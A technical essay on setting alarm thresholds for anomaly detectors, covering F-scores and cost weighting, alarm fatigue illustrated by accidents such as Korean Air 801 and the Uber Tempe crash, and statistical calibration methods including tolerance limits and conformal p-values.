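The weight an F-score gives a missed fault relative to a false alarm depends on how good the detector already is. At a score of F, missing one more fault lowers the score as much as (1 + β²)/F − 1 additional false alarms. For F1, that is one false alarm at a perfect score, three at a score of 0.5 and 19 at 0.1. For F0.5, it is 0.25, 1.5 and 11.5. Choosing the threshold by F-score therefore favours catching faults when the detector is poor, and improving the model changes the relative weight of a miss even though nothing about the machine has changed.

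The formula also gives the alarm threshold that maximises the score, a fault probability of F/(1 + β²), where F is the best attainable score. If F is 0.8, the threshold is 40% for F1 and 64% for F0.5. If a turbine failure costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the cost rule would set the threshold at 0.1%.

F-scores also vary with the base rate, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has an F1 score of 0.90 if 10% of inputs are faults, but 0.15 if only 0.1% are. Ferrer therefore advises against comparing F-scores across datasets with different base rates.

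An F-beta score doesn't require a count of true negatives, so it suits event-based tests, where a quiet month has no definite number of normal events. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) proves that every F-beta score ranks detectors consistently, although the best choice, according to its title, is rarely F1. A consistent ranking may still put the detector whose errors do more harm first. F0.5 is defensible for spacecraft if most marked anomalies are minor and engineers' time is scarce, but it doesn't account for the cost of losing the spacecraft.

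### Delay, second inspections and severity

If every miss has the same cost, a warning ten seconds before a failure counts the same as one ten days before. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) includes a cost table from the company's experts that accounts for timing. It sorts trucks into five classes by how soon an anonymous engine component will fail. Calling a truck healthy costs 200 if the failure is fairly distant and 500 if it is imminent. Predicting a failure but underestimating its urgency costs 200 to 400. An unnecessary check costs 7 to 10, depending on how urgent the false warning was.

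With these costs, treating all 5,045 test trucks as healthy would cost 56,100, and treating them all as about to fail would cost 49,671, so a useful model has to cost less than 49,671. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* simplifies the task to telling healthy trucks from trucks at risk and searches for the threshold with the lowest cost under the official table. That search requires labelled failures, so it can't be used with an unsupervised detector.

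Waiting for more data can reduce both errors. In the intensive-care contest, one entry suppressed 77% of the false alarms and 6% of the true ones in real time. With another 30 seconds of data, it suppressed 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the true ones. But a 30-second delay matters to a patient whose heart has stopped. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), the contest's web page, cites a standard that requires monitors to respond within 10 seconds. Clifford and colleagues call the longer delay debatable but suggest reconsidering the limit.

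Instead of shutting the machine down or leaving it running, the operator can order a second inspection, like the "do more tests" option that Ferrer describes for a doctor with an unclear brain scan. Suppose a needless shutdown costs 100, a missed fault costs 10,000 and an inspection that always finds the truth costs 1. Without inspections, the operator should shut the machine down when the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. With them, the operator should inspect from 0.01% and shut down immediately only above 99%. If the machine has to keep running during the inspection and a fault would do another 500 of damage in that time, the operator should shut down immediately above about 17%. A cheap inspection therefore justifies a more sensitive detector, if the fault develops slowly enough for someone to check it.

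The weighting also depends on where the second inspection takes place. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares two production lines. If workers inspect the products that the detector passes, they can catch its misses, but each false alarm wastes a good product. If the passed products go straight to customers, misses matter more.

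Misses also differ in severity. Wheat and colleagues contrast missing dangerous bacteria in food, which can put a consumer in hospital, with missing a bubble in a coat of paint. In Elkan's example, a credit card company loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment. He assumes that refusing a fraudulent payment earns the company $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the payment's value. The company should then refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 4%.

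The card company knows the transaction amount before it decides, whereas an anomaly score doesn't measure how much damage a fault would do. A loose sensor can score higher than a crack in a turbine blade. Engineers can partly make up for this by setting lower thresholds on the channels that would show the most destructive faults, if they know which channels those are.

### Pricing a death or limiting the risk

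The cost rule requires a number for C_miss even when a miss could kill someone. One argument for choosing that number openly is that every threshold already implies one. Suppose that lowering a boiler detector's threshold would prevent one death for every 20,000 extra false alarms, and that each false alarm costs $500. An operator who keeps the old threshold has decided not to spend $10 million to prevent a death. If another detector in the same plant could prevent a death for $500,000, comparing the two would show where the same money would prevent more deaths.

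Elkan notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money, and Ferrer recommends consulting experts in the task. An engineer who refuses to put a monetary value on a death may still be able to say how likely a crack must be before she would stop the turbine. If her answer is 1%, she is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless stop.

The main argument against pricing is that it ignores who bears the risk. The expected cost is the same whether one worker faces a 1-in-100 chance of death or 100 workers each face a 1-in-10,000 chance, and it can justify leaving the one worker in danger if protection is expensive. The owner saves the money, but the worker may not have agreed to the risk. A practical objection is that, for catastrophic faults, the calculation multiplies a very large cost by a very small probability that nobody has measured. A tenfold error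 in that probability changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the price of a life.

The alternative is to set a maximum tolerable risk and require the plant to stay below it, whatever that costs. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that an undetected fault kills someone. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 years of operation and kills someone whenever the detector misses it, the detector may miss at most 1% of these faults. Showing that it does takes at least 299 such faults, or about 300,000 years of operation. The operator therefore can't show that an unsupervised detector meets such a limit, and the plant needs protection that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a pressure-relief valve.

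A detector that sounds constantly technically satisfies a limit on misses, but people stop responding to it. A limit also gives the operator no reason to reduce the risk further when doing so would be inexpensive. The operator can combine the two approaches by first excluding every design that exceeds the tolerable risk and then choosing the least expensive of the rest.

Putting a price on a missed failure is easier to defend when a spacecraft has nobody aboard, because the agency that saves money on investigations also bears the loss. But minimising average cost makes most sense when the same owner faces many similar risks. The owner of 1,000 pumps can treat a few failures a year as a running expense, whereas an agency with a single probe on its way to a comet can't offset its loss against other missions. The agency might reasonably set C_miss well above the price of a replacement, especially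 if the comet won't return for decades.

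## How false alarms lead to missed failures

A more sensitive detector can leave more faults unattended if people answer fewer alarms as more of them turn out to be false. The agency's reason to tolerate false alarms is that losing a spacecraft is far worse than wasting an engineer's afternoon. That argument assumes people respond to every alarm, and the expected-cost rule already limits it when faults are rare.

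### Effective detection

A detector prevents damage only if it flags the fault and someone then acts in time:

effective detection = recall × probability of a timely response to a real alarm.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% but raises so many false alarms that the crew responds to only 30% of its alarms. Out of 1,000 faults, the crew would deal with 285. With a second detector that has a recall of 80%, the crew responds to 90% of alarms and would deal with 720 faults. The first detector would be better only if the crew responded to at least 76% of its alarms.

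The calculation assumes that the crew skips real and false alarms equally often. If the crew can usually tell which alarms are real by glancing at a pressure gauge, they might answer 30% of all alarms but 90% of the real ones. The first detector's effective detection would then be 85.5%. Whether false alarms cause missed failures therefore depends largely on whether people can tell which alarms are safe to skip.

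### What happens to the response

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted volunteers while they worked on another task. About 90% of the volunteers answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

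Someone who matches probabilities responds to an alarm with a probability equal to the detector's precision, so effective detection is recall times precision. The table shows the consequences when one input in 1,000 comes from a fault and anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for normal inputs and 4 for faults.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Effective detection |
|---|---|---|---|
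| 2.0 | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| 3.0 | 84% | 38% | 32% |
| 3.6 | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| 4.0 | 50% | 94% | 47% |
| 5.0 | 16% | almost 100% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 3.6 to 2.0 raises recall by half but reduces effective detection by more than nine-tenths. Weighting misses more heavily would not change the best threshold here, because 3.6 already leaves close to the fewest faults unattended.

False alarms can also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor, with an automatic aid that warned of failures. An aid that tended to raise false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one that tended to miss failures. It made the students less willing to act on a warning and less willing to trust the aid when it gave no warning, so they had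 to divide their attention more. The aid that missed failures appeared to affect only how much they trusted it when it gave no warning.

These volunteers worked in short sessions, and no lives depended on how they responded to an alarm. Professionals may behave differently, as they did in one large field study. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts that warned controllers of possible collisions between aircraft. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

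That is close to the level at which Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting a detector. But the controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and judge each conflict themselves. An engineer who receives a high anomaly score from a neural network with 100 input channels may have no independent way to check it. For many detectors, the share of alarms that are false is also far higher than 45%.

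*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. About 87% of the alarms about patients' vital signs in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Some of these were correct readings that didn't matter, so the share that were strictly false was lower. The more alarms requiring no action a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer the next response took.

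A larger study by the same group did not reproduce this result. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues analysed 551 hours of video and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 (about 0.5%) required action. Response time was not associated with the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, but it did lengthen as the shift went on. This suggests that ordinary tiredness may explain part of what looks like alarm fatigue, the gradual loss of responsiveness in people who hear too many alarms.

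The second study weakens the claim that a burst of unnecessary alarms slows the next response. It provides little evidence about the effect of years of unreliable alarms, because every nurse worked with monitors whose alarms almost never mattered. Testing that effect would require a comparison with a ward where most alarms were worth answering.

### Late, ignored and switched off

The nurses in the 2017 study answered most alarms slowly, with an adjusted median of about 10 minutes, but their median for alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm was 1.2 minutes. If response times followed an exponential curve, nurses would answer 28% of the ordinary alarms and 94% of the lethal-rhythm alarms within five minutes. A ten-minute delay amounts to a missed detection for a patient who has stopped breathing, though it hardly matters for a bearing that will last another month. The difference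 between the two medians also suggests that nurses respond to the severity an alarm indicates, even when nearly all alarms are unnecessary. An anomaly score usually doesn't indicate severity.

In June 2009, a train in Washington, DC, hit a stopped train that a faulty circuit had failed to register. The control system produced about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty circuits, or one every 76 seconds. Investigators concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the dispatchers. They inferred this from the number of alarms rather than from measurements of the dispatchers' behavior, but it is hard to see how anyone could have investigated each alert.

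People can also switch an alarm off, turn down its volume or narrow the conditions that trigger it. This removes real warnings along with false ones. It also leaves less evidence of the problem than ignoring alarms does, because a log of unanswered alarms shows that something is wrong with the alarms or the response. Accident statistics often group disabled or quietened alarms with ignored ones. The main accreditation body for US hospitals recorded 80 alarm-related deaths over a few years, but its count includes alarms that staff had turned off or could not hear as well as alarms they ignored.

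### Korean Air flight 801

On August 6, 1997, a Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a ground-based warning system would have alerted a controller 64 seconds before the crash if the Federal Aviation Administration had not restricted it.

The system compared each aircraft's actual and predicted altitude with a safe minimum for the area. If an aircraft was too low, it warned the controller, who could then warn the pilots. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the FAA installed the system in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers were getting many nuisance warnings, so technicians wrote software that blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles. The change took effect in February 1995 and left only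 a ring one nautical mile wide, about 4% of the original area. The system no longer covered the airport or any part of the final approach.

FAA representatives described the restriction as temporary, but it was still in force two and a half years later. An inspection in July 1995 recorded it as an "informational" item that required no correction. New software in April 1996 kept the restriction, and the report of another inspection a year later didn't mention it. The FAA could not tell investigators the specific reason for the change, but a later account of the accident, the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, attributes it to "reliability concerns".

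After the crash, the FAA adjusted the software and restored full coverage within 17 days. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which would have added up to about 16,000 between February 1995 and the night of the accident. The original settings presumably produced more. Nobody can know how a controller would have treated the next alarm after so many false ones, but the study of collision alerts gives some reason to hope that experienced controllers would have looked at the screen.

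The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time to prevent the crash, but the warning would have had to reach the crew through two controllers. The aircraft had already switched to the radio frequency of the airport tower, which had no certified radar display. The radar controller would have had to notice the alarm and call the tower controller, who would then have called the crew. That night the radar controller was not following the flight. He did not notice a visual warning that a separate, still active system showed on his other display from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it. The blocked system would also have sounded an audible alarm, which is harder to overlook.

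The crew did receive warnings in the cockpit. An automatic voice announced the aircraft's height above the ground, and 12 seconds before impact it called "minimums", the height at which the pilots had to see the runway or climb away. Three seconds later it warned that they were descending too fast, and the first officer replied that the descent rate was okay. The NTSB calculated that if the crew had begun to climb at the "minimums" call, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. Thrust began to increase only about four seconds before impact. The investigators wrote that the crew seemed confused by the warnings, and didn't blame earlier false alarms for the slow response.

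The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's poorly prepared and executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the blocked warning as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training. The warning system used a fixed altitude rule, so the accident provides no evidence about how often unsupervised deep detectors fail, but it shows how an organisation can remove a useful alarm to get rid of nuisance ones and then lose track of having done so. The same could happen to a factory that mutes a noisy anomaly detector on one production line. The quick repair after the crash also suggests that the FAA could have adjusted the conditions that set off the alarms, which would have been better than blocking every alarm near the airport.

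### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had delayed its response through a function that the NTSB's 2019 investigation report calls action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

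The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited for one second. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the force of the impact. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. It did this with 0.2 seconds left, and the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

The car was doing about 43 miles an hour when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 15 miles an hour, or at about 25 if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to work. A slower impact would have improved her chances of survival.

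Most of the time was lost because the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her previous movements, which it needed to predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Removing the one-second delay would not have fixed either problem.

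Uber's design depended on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the software warned her only a fifth of a second before the collision. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor supervision of operators. The car's software tracked and classified objects and was not an unsupervised deep detector either. The accident is relevant here only because it shows that a filter that waits for confirmation uses up time. Its designers have to show that enough time remains for whoever or whatever is supposed to respond. A one-second delay would be harmless in a detector of bearing wear.

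### When the response does the damage

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Stopping a turbine unnecessarily puts it through an extra cycle of cooling and heating, and a mechanic who opens a healthy machine may reassemble it incorrectly. In the extreme case, responding to a false alarm could do more harm than almost any missed failure. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system misidentified sunlight on high clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged the alarm false.

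If responding to a false alarm can cause the same kind of harm as a missed failure, the severity of that harm is no longer a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that lowering a threshold catches one more dangerous fault for every 1,000 extra false alarms, and that one needless repair in 500 introduces an equally dangerous fault. If the crew makes a repair after every alarm, lowering the threshold prevents one fault and creates two, however severe those faults are. A cheap inspection before each repair would change the result, provided that the inspection is unlikely to damage anything.

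Smaller costs from false alarms can also add up to more than correct alerts save. McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* describes a company whose equipment needed servicing about four times a year, at around $1,500 a time. The company learned to predict about a quarter of its breakdowns. It still had to make the repairs, so it saved only a little over 10% on each, mainly by avoiding overtime and rushed deliveries of parts. Its false positive rate was about 10%. If this means that one alert in ten was false, nine correct alerts saved about $1,350, and one unnecessary service at the full price would cost more than that.

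Airlines face a similar problem when software recommends removing a part before it fails. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance firms were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. A needless removal can take an aircraft out of service and send a working part to a repair shop. Mechanics who see this repeatedly have good reason to doubt later alerts.

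Suppliers advertise low rates of needless removals. AFI KLM E&M, the maintenance business of Air France and KLM, states in *Prognos® for Aircraft* that repair shops confirmed a fault in all of the hundreds of parts removed because of its alerts. If there were 300 parts and they were representative, the true share of needless removals would probably be below 1%. The company aims to issue alerts 30 to 50 flights before a fault takes effect, which leaves time for an inspection. According to Aviation Week's *What's Holding Back Predictive Maintenance*, Honeywell reports false positives below 5% and, for pneumatic parts, a no-fault-found rate of 2%.

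These are the companies' own figures, and it is unclear whether the 5% is a share of alerts or of healthy parts. If 5% of healthy parts trigger alerts and one part in 100 is failing, about five in six alerts could be false.

A low rate of needless removals also doesn't show how many failures the software misses. Honeywell estimates that its system can prevent about 35% of failures in auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply an aircraft with power on the ground. Airlines may accept that, because they still do ordinary inspections and a failed unit often causes only a delay. For a part whose failure could bring down the aircraft, airlines would need some other protection against the remaining 65%, however much mechanics trusted the alerts.

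## Setting a threshold from normal data alone

Suppliers can count needless removals only after mechanics have opened the parts, but an operator has to choose a new detector's threshold before the first alert, usually with only a calibration set of normal data. These data are enough to limit the false positive rate. The reliability of that limit depends on the method's assumptions about the scores and on the number of scores.

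### Standard deviations and percentiles

The simplest rule sets the threshold k standard deviations above the mean score. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on a time-series detector, lists this rule among four common ones and takes the mean and standard deviation from the training scores. Training scores are usually lower than scores on new normal data, so held-out scores are a safer choice. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1% of normal readings exceed the threshold when k is 2.33, and 0.13% do when k is 3.

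Anomaly scores rarely follow a bell curve. Many detectors score by squared error, which is never negative and has a long upper tail even if the errors follow a bell curve. If bell-curve errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their squares have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The table applies the rule to these squares and compares the resulting threshold with the correct percentile.

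| Intended false positive rate | Threshold from mean and standard deviation | Actual false positive rate | Threshold from the correct percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.33 | 6.8% | 3.84 |
| 1% | 4.29 | 3.8% | 6.63 |
| 0.1% | 5.37 | 2.0% | 10.83 |
| 0.01% | 6.26 | 1.2% | 15.14 |

The error grows as the target gets stricter. Reducing the intended rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, reduces the actual rate only about threefold. For any score distribution, the rule guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% when k is 3. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require a k of about 10.

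The percentile rule makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator sorts the calibration scores and sets the threshold at the score that the intended share of them exceeds. The last column of the table uses the exact percentiles, but in practice they have to be estimated from the calibration scores. With 1,000 scores, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, so the estimate varies from one set to another. The actual false positive rate would lie between 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. A target of 0.01% allows one false alarm per 10,000 normal scores, so 1,000 scores are too few to set the threshold this way.

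### Estimating the tail

Smoothing the calibration scores can provide thresholds beyond the highest one. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on each score and adds the curves, which gives every possible score a positive probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, which introduces the software package nonconform, offers this option but warns that it carries no guarantee for a finite number of scores.

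The estimate beyond the highest score depends almost entirely on the width of the small curves. Suppose the highest of 1,000 squared errors is 10.8 and the next is 9.5. If each small curve has a standard deviation of 0.8, the estimated chance that a normal reading scores above 12 is about 1 in 15,000. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the estimate is 1 in 740,000. The true chance is 1 in 1,900, so a threshold based on either estimate would produce far more false alarms than intended.

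Extreme value theory gives a better reason for choosing a particular shape. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high cutoff approximately follow the same family of distributions, the generalised Pareto. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) compares this theorem to the central limit theorem, which gives a similar result for averages.

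The peaks-over-threshold method uses the theorem in three steps. It chooses a preliminary cutoff u, which a share p of the calibration scores exceeds. It then fits a generalised Pareto curve to the excesses above u, which gives a scale σ and a shape ξ. For a target rate of α, the final threshold is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(p/α) if ξ is zero. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that the scores have an upper limit. A related method, which *FourStat* also describes, divides the scores into blocks and fits a curve to the highest score in each.

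Suppose 30 of 1,500 squared errors exceed a cutoff u of 5.41, by an average of 1.79. If ξ is zero, the threshold for a target of 0.01% is 14.9, close to the correct 15.1. But an estimate of ξ from 30 excesses can easily be wrong by 0.2. With the same average excess, a ξ of 0.2 would give a threshold of 18.9 and an actual false positive rate of 0.0014%, while a ξ of −0.2 would give 12.4 and 0.04%. A lower cutoff would supply more excesses, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) points out that it would also bias the fit by including scores that don't belong to the tail.

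*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve to the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them. Its target false-positive rate is 1%, which puts the threshold well within the range of the observed scores, where an ordinary percentile would give a similar threshold. The paper describes the 1% as a target and "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

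Peaks over threshold is most useful for target false-alarm rates below 1/N, where N is the number of calibration scores. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) makes this point but tests the method only at 1% and 0.1%. The fit can also fail. In the 2024 comparison of industrial detectors, the curve's parameters could not be calculated for some methods.

### A limit with a stated confidence

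A tolerance limit works without assuming a particular distribution of scores, and it accounts for chance variation in the calibration set. The statistician Samuel Wilks proposed the idea in 1941. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applies it to factory images.

The operator chooses a highest acceptable false positive rate α and a probability δ that the limit fails, which is 5% for a confidence of 95%. The m calibration scores must be independent, and the operator sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at the lowest rank r for which

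P(Z ≥ m − r + 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Z is the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The detector raises an alarm only if a new score is strictly above the threshold. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ, its false positive rate is then at most α.

To see why, let q be the unknown score that a share α of all normal inputs exceed. At most that share exceeds any threshold at or above q. The score at rank r is at or above q if at least m − r + 1 of the m calibration scores are at or above q. Each calibration score has a probability α of being that high, so the number that are behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Deng proves that the result also holds when scores are tied.

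The highest threshold the rule can give is the highest calibration score. It is too low only if all m scores fall below q, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

For an α of 1%, the result is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 normal examples. Earlier, the same calculation gave 299 as the number of detected faults needed to demonstrate a recall of 99%. Solving for α gives the lowest target that m examples can support, 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is 1.98% for 150 examples.

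| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Normal examples needed for 95% confidence | Threshold with 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9th-highest score |
| 5% | 59 | 3rd-highest score |
| 2% | 149 | highest score |
| 1% | 299 | none |
| 0.5% | 598 | none |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | none |

With 150 normal examples, even a threshold set at the highest score gives only 78% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 1%, and 14% confidence that it is at most 0.1%. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is at most α takes roughly 3/α examples. The plant with 100 sensor channels would need about 3 million independent normal scores for a rate of 1 in a million, and about 15 million for a rate of 2 in 10 million, at which half of its alarms would be real.

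With only the minimum number of examples, the threshold is higher than necessary. On average, only 0.33% of new normal inputs exceed the highest of 299 scores, a third of the permitted rate. With 1,000 examples, the operator could use the fifth-highest score as the threshold, which 0.5% of new normal inputs exceed on average. Extra normal data therefore allow a lower threshold, which can catch more faults.

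### Deng's tests on factory images

Deng tested three detectors on factory images taken with three optical methods, using three random splits of the normal images. Each split had 300 images for training, 150 for calibration and 200 for measuring the false positive rate. For a target false positive rate of 10%, the threshold was the ninth-highest calibration score. The average false positive rates for the nine combinations of detector and optical method ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. This is consistent with theory, since a new normal score has a 9/151, or 6.0%, chance of exceeding the ninth-highest of 150.

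Recall varied much more, ranging from 8.9% to 70.7% for small point defects. The table shows some of the combinations. DINOv2 works much like PatchCore but takes its features from a different network. The PaDiM-style detector fits a bell curve to the features at each position in the image.

| Detector and optical method | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall for point defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, LSM-2 | 0.974 | 6.8% | 70.7% |
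| DINOv2, LSM-1 | 0.927 | 6.7% | 56.5% |
| PaDiM-style, LSM-2 | 0.923 | 5.8% | 31.3% |
| PatchCore, LSM-2 | 0.893 | 6.7% | 26.3% |
| PaDiM-style, ASM | 0.802 | 4.8% | 8.9% |

The second and third rows have almost the same AUROC and similar false positive rates, but one detector caught nearly twice the share of defects that the other did. Part of the difference may be because the AUROC covers all defect types, while the recall covers only small defects.

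Recall also depended on the split. The detector in the first row caught 15 of the 33 point defects (45.5%) in one split and 29 (87.9%) in another, while its AUROC changed by only about 0.006. Many of the defects probably scored close to the threshold, where a small change in the calibration images or the model was enough to turn detections into misses. An operator with only one calibration set and no defects to test on could not tell whether their detector's recall was high or low.

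Some correct alarms may also have been triggered by something other than the defect. Deng found that the highest-scoring part of the image overlapped the defect in 230 of 378 alarms. He then compared each image's scores with the positions of defects in other images. In eight of the nine combinations, the overlap with the correct defect was not clearly more frequent than the overlap with the wrong ones. For the detector in the first row, the rates were 68.7% and 68.0%. It may have been responding to a region that stands out in most images, although the test has little power when defects look alike and occur in the same place.

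On a second collection, photographs of magnetic tiles, the false positive rate averaged 7.3% for one detector and 7.5% for another, but in one split it was 12.3%, above the 10% limit. The rule allows about 3% of calibration sets to fail, so one failure among six thresholds could be chance and is not strong evidence against the rule. The failure may also have occurred because some tiles came from the same production batch, so their scores were not independent. If 150 images came from 15 batches and all the images in a batch scored nearly the same, the calibration set would provide only about as much information as 15 independent images. The lowest limit it could support would then be 18%.

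### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn a score into a p-value, which measures how unusual the score is compared with the calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration scores. Suppose there are 99 of them. If a new reading scores higher than all but two, its p-value is (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03. If it scores higher than all 99, its p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible. An operator who wants a false positive rate of at most 5% raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which happens when at most four calibration scores are as high as the new one.

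The method relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration readings and a new normal reading are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress that this kind of guarantee holds for any model, even an extremely poor one, and for any number of calibration examples. The model must not change after training, though. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* lists several common detectors that don't meet this condition.

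Successive readings from a machine are not exchangeable, because one warm minute usually follows another. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which predicts when robots will fail at a task, avoids part of this problem by using the highest score from each successful run. Engineers monitoring a pump could likewise use the highest score from each healthy day. With 99 such days, they could set a threshold that keeps false alarms to at most 5% of healthy days on average, however closely the minutes within a day are related, provided the days themselves are exchangeable.

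### An average over calibration sets

The conformal method needs only 99 examples for a limit of 1%, while the tolerance limit needs 299, because the conformal method limits only the average false positive rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 99 examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The false positive rate will exceed 1% for 37% of such sets and will exceed 3% for about 5% of them. Much lower rates for other sets bring the average to exactly 1%.

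In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) argue that a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets may not satisfy someone who has paid for one expensive dataset and will use it for years. They developed corrected p-values that are valid, with a chosen confidence, for the particular calibration set being used. Their correction covers all false positive rates at once, while Deng's rule gives the same kind of assurance for one rate chosen in advance. It also raises the threshold and therefore lowers recall.

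A shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different readings dependent. If its scores happen to be low, every new reading looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that this invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values into a single test of whether a batch contains any anomalies. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test designed to give a false alarm for 5% of normal batches gives one for 20.5%.

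### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is limited. The false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false (counted as zero when there are no alarms), is closer to what a maintenance crew cares about. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this rate for a batch of readings. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one at rank k with k × α/m, where α is now the highest acceptable false discovery rate and m is the number of readings. It then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and raises an alarm for that reading and all those ranked before it.

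The table shows eight readings with an α of 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | yes | alarm |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.025 | yes | alarm |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.0375 | no | alarm |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | alarm |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.0625 | no | quiet |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.075 | no | quiet |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.0875 | no | quiet |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.1 | no | quiet |

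The third reading raises an alarm because the fourth is within its own limit. A simple cutoff at 0.10 would also have flagged the fifth. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.3, only the first two readings would have raised an alarm. The procedure is therefore stricter when fewer readings look unusual.

Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still limits the false discovery rate when the p-values share a calibration set, again on average over calibration sets. A demonstration with the nonconform package used a public space shuttle dataset, 1,000 calibration examples and a false discovery rate limit of 20%. In that demonstration, 18% of the alarms were false and recall was 99%.

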